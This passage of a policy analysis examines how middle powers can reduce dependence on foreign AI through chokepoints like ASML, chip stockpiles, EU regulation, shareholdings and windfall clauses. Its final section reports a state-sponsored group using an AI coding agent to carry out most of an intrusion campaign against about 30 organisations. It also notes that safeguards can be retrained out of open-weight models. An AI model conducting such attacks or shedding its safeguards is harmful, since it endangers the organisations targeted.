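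Countries that depend on foreign AI technology usually have to make political concessions to get it. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China in return for American chips, and wider agreements may carry similar terms. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters, which said that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, but its wording could cover a group of American allies building their own AI. *Digital Disintegration* calls such selective alliances "techno-blocs" and argues that they bring companies into state-led governance of AI infrastructure.

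Guarantees are least reliable in a serious crisis. No court can force an American president to keep a political promise to Britain, and a crisis would give him reasons to break it. The Tech Prosperity Deal between the two countries came with talk of £150 billion of investment in Britain, but it was reportedly paused within a year, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that a parliamentary committee cited the June order to show how precarious Britain's position was.

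A guarantee of access would be much stronger if the dependent country had a copy of the model in a secure data centre within its borders, as Britain has American missiles aboard its own submarines. The developer and Washington would have to accept a greater risk of theft, so probably only a few close allies could get such terms.

### The Netherlands and ASML

A country that controls an input the AI industry needs can retaliate against a cut-off by withholding that input. The Netherlands is the obvious example, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* warns that trying to make everything at home might improve resilience but reduces a country's chances of gaining this kind of influence. The money would go into copying what others already make instead of developing something they cannot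 do without.

Nobody knows how much influence such an input gives, because researchers have not tested it empirically, as *Challenges to Chokepoints* points out. In the best-known dispute, the country with the chokepoint was the one under pressure. From 2022 to 2024 the United States negotiated with the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling some of its older machines to China, and the Dutch government introduced export licences largely as Washington wanted. The United States also has some control over the Dutch chokepoint, because ASML's newest machines use a light source developed in San Diego and American export rules reach some foreign equipment made with American technology.

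A Dutch export ban would also work slowly. TSMC could keep making chips on the machines it has, at least until they needed parts or servicing, and existing data centres would keep running. American developers would feel the effect over months and years, as new chip factories failed to open. The American government, by contrast, can cut off access to a model in an afternoon. Threatening a ban might help the Dutch in a long negotiation, but in a sudden confrontation they would lose access to AI long before the Americans ran short of chips.

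Using a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to find a way round it. In 2019, during a dispute over colonial-era reparations, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make screens and memory chips. Japan made 70 to 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Tech Cold War* (2026). South Korean companies kept their factories running, found other suppliers and developed some of the materials themselves, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* describes a similar reaction in China, which is working on its own extreme ultraviolet machine. A prototype is a long way from a machine that prints chips reliably, so the chokepoint on these machines will probably last much longer than Japan's did.

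### How oil producers took control

Oil producers are the best-known example of countries that won control of a vital industry from a few foreign companies. In the early 1950s seven companies, five of them American, controlled most of the oil outside North America and the communist countries. Their concessions gave them exclusive rights to the oil under large areas, often for decades, in return for royalties. Yew and colleagues describe how the company that became BP used complicated royalty formulas in its disputes with Iran, turning political questions into technical ones. Aramco, then an American company, hired historians and political scientists to present its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building the nation. Yew and colleagues find much the same language in Nvidia's marketing of sovereign AI.

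Iran tried to take control of its oil by itself in 1951, when it nationalised the industry. The big oil companies refused to buy Iranian oil and pumped more in Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Iran's production fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day to about 20,000, and in 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow its prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. A year later foreign companies were running the industry again, although Iran kept formal ownership.

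Two decades later, the oil-producing countries won. Five of them had founded OPEC in 1960, after the oil companies cut the official price used to calculate their taxes. By 1970 demand was growing quickly and American wells had little spare capacity. Libya first put pressure on a smaller company, Occidental, which got nearly all its foreign oil there and could not replace it. Occidental agreed to higher prices and taxes that September, and the larger companies soon had to do the same. Between 1971 and 1976 Algeria, Libya, Iraq, Kuwait and Venezuela took over all or most of their oil industries. Saudi Arabia completed its purchase of Aramco in 1980.

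The main difference was that buyers could replace Iran's oil in 1951, but twenty years later they could not replace the oil of the producing countries as a whole. The companies had also invested in wells and pipelines that they could not move. Most of them kept buying the oil after losing the fields, so they had something to lose by ending the relationship. Meanwhile, the producing countries had trained more engineers and could hire contractors for the work they could not do themselves.

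A country that buys AI has few of the advantages that oil producers had. It could seize a foreign company's data centre, but if the chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, $10 billion of them would be worth only $1.7 billion after five years. The company could also delete its model remotely on the first day. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are in a position more like the oil producers', though Iran's experience shows the risk of acting alone.

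Countries that import AI may be able to learn from how oil importers responded to the price shock of 1973. In 1974 a group of them founded the International Energy Agency, whose members must now hold emergency stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Brookings proposes that middle powers buy and maintain joint stocks of AI chips. These would be expensive, since $1 billion of chips would lose about $300 million in value in the first year. But unlike oil, chips are not consumed when used, so researchers could use them until a crisis came.

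### What the European market is worth

Leaving a large market costs a supplier more in lost sales. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers, test their models and order a model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion could therefore be fined up to $900 million.

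The company would compare that with its profit in Europe. If the profit were $1 billion a year, one maximum fine would take most of it, so the company would probably rather spend $100 million to comply. If it expected to pay the maximum every year, it might well leave. Companies have already withheld AI products from the EU. In 2024, for example, Meta kept some of its models out, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Countries with smaller markets have even less bargaining power, since a supplier can give up those markets more easily.

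The Commission can set conditions for companies that want to sell in Europe, but it cannot make them sell there. Its powers give even less protection if Washington orders a company to stop selling, because the company, not Washington, would lose the profits. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how American companies behave, but calls regulation without a capability of Europe's own "dependence management".

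A government can also use its own purchases to bargain. *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech*, from the British think tank IPPR, examined £19.2 billion of British public sector spending with its 150 largest technology suppliers. Only 15 percent went to firms that were British-owned, had British headquarters and a mostly British workforce, and did not mainly resell foreign products. IPPR wants the state to buy as one customer and to include the right to switch suppliers in its contracts. This would cost little, but the right to switch is useful only if there is a good alternative supplier.

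### Where the recommendations differ

Woodward and Rogoyski, Brookings, and IPPR all reject complete self-sufficiency. They disagree more about what countries should build together and about whether to use supply-chain inputs as leverage.

| | Woodward and Rogoyski | Brookings | IPPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Any dependent state | Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle powers | Britain |
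| What to build | Capacity to run and test open-weight models | Shared AI for robots, industry and critical infrastructure | Some domestic capability, alongside allies with more |
| Supply-chain inputs | Part of the negotiation over access | A reason for mutual restraint, not a means of pressure | Collective leverage in case of a standoff |

Woodward and Rogoyski's plan is the cheapest and depends least on other governments. They focus mainly on cyber security and think a poor country would gain more from basic precautions, such as updating its software, than from training a model. Their plan would keep essential services going but would do much less for a country whose industries were falling behind.

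Brookings wants middle powers to specialise in systems for places such as hospitals, ports and power grids, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as what it costs. Its starting point is Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, which aims to finish a robotics model around 2030. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but admits that likely public funding would provide only tens of billions. China is also far ahead in robot use, having installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

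*Locked in*, published by the think tank IPPR in November 2026, concludes that Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint by itself and should join countries that together could become indispensable. It also finds that British strengths such as chip design give little bargaining power. This is a problem for the proposal, because the Netherlands or South Korea would have to risk American retaliation partly on Britain's behalf. Britain would need to offer them something in return, perhaps money, a market for their products or the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

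Brookings also doubts that open threats are wise, because they would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. This concern is reasonable, since a cut-off would hurt middle powers much sooner than the United States. But a chokepoint can deter even if nobody mentions it, so the two think tanks may disagree more about diplomacy than about what to build.

Frazier objects to the race for national control of AI. He fears that when governments treat AI as a strategic asset, military projects get most of the money and attention, researchers share less across borders, and each country's precautions alarm the others. He suggests that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5 percent, into independent funds for uses like health care and education. He mainly criticizes complete domestic control, which few countries can hope to achieve. A pooled frontier project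 with a defence budget might threaten other countries, but a Kenyan hospital running an open-weight model on local chips would not.

Another objection is that national programmes leave buyers dependent on the same chipmakers. About 70 percent of the government-backed AI projects that CNAS tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Yew and colleagues cite research that identifies Nvidia as one of the first and main promoters of the phrase "sovereign AI", and note that Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India. Engineers who learn on one company's products may find it harder to switch to another's.

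A country that buys its chips from abroad still depends on their maker, but the chips it already has will keep working, perhaps for years, after the maker stops selling it more. That advantage would shrink if chips reported their location or accepted remote commands. Members of the US Congress have proposed requiring location checks on exported chips to prevent smuggling.

### Sharing ownership and income

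A country that cannot influence who gets access to AI might still share in the profits. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and others have proposed giving the public a stake of up to 50 percent in frontier AI companies, to start a sovereign wealth fund for all citizens. New Statesman points out that Britain lacks the domestic companies to even begin such a debate. The American proposal might make things worse for foreigners, because the United States would then profit whenever these companies raised prices abroad.

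Countries without AI developers of their own can buy shares in foreign ones, now that Anthropic has listed its shares. If a country pays foreign suppliers $1 billion a year and they keep a fifth as profit, it would need shares that represent $200 million of annual profit to offset that amount. At 50 times earnings, those shares would cost $10 billion. They would protect the country if prices and profits rose, but they would not prevent it from losing access to AI. The host state could also freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

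Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is a small domestic example of this kind of investment. IPPR wants the government to return any windfall gains from such investments to the public. If the fund grew tenfold, it would be worth about £70 per resident.

A windfall commitment would benefit even countries with nothing to invest. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits that amount to a substantial share of world output. The promise costs little now because nobody expects to keep it soon. A company might pledge, for example, 1 percent of its profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of anything above that. If it earned 2 percent of today's world output, or about $2.4 trillion, it would owe roughly $250 billion a year, or $30 for each person in the world. The seven largest American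 technology companies together earn only a quarter of that $2.4 trillion.

An AI company may find it easiest to promise other countries a share of its profits when they least need the money, and it might try to escape the promise later. When OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved the rest for its non-profit parent. It removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring, although the parent received a large shareholding. A treaty or an enforceable contract would be harder to abandon, but the company's host state would have to let large sums leave the country. The recipients would also depend on the donors, and could become rentier states.

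### Spreading capability and spreading misuse

Independence from a supplier also removes the supplier's control over dangerous uses. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on its own service. If the group had downloaded an equally capable open-weight model, no developer would have been monitoring its use, and no one could have withdrawn the model afterwards. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

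The same campaign is evidence that keeping models closed doesn't prevent misuse. The companies that defended open models in July 2026 argued that defenders need systems comparable to the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, and that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that a full attempt to attack a realistic simulated company network cost only about £65, though no public model could yet complete the attack. A country without good defensive AI would face such attempts anyway.

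The weight each argument deserves depends on how the model is used. For translation or medical records, a downloadable model gives a country independence at little risk to anyone else. For finding unknown software vulnerabilities, a four-month delay before open-weight models catch up may be valuable, because defenders can repair their systems first if they have access to the closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want developers to give priority access to cyber agencies and incident response teams in allied countries, and to operators of critical infrastructure, even when they restrict a model for everyone else. Those defenders would still depend on the developer and its host state.

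Several governments could instead share a strong model that they ran on their own computers but did not publish. They could restrict dangerous requests and keep records of use, and no single foreign government could switch the model off. But they would be free of the developer's rules. A member state could use its copy for mass surveillance, which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon do with its models. To prevent this, the other members would need the right to inspect how that state used the model and the power to suspend its access.
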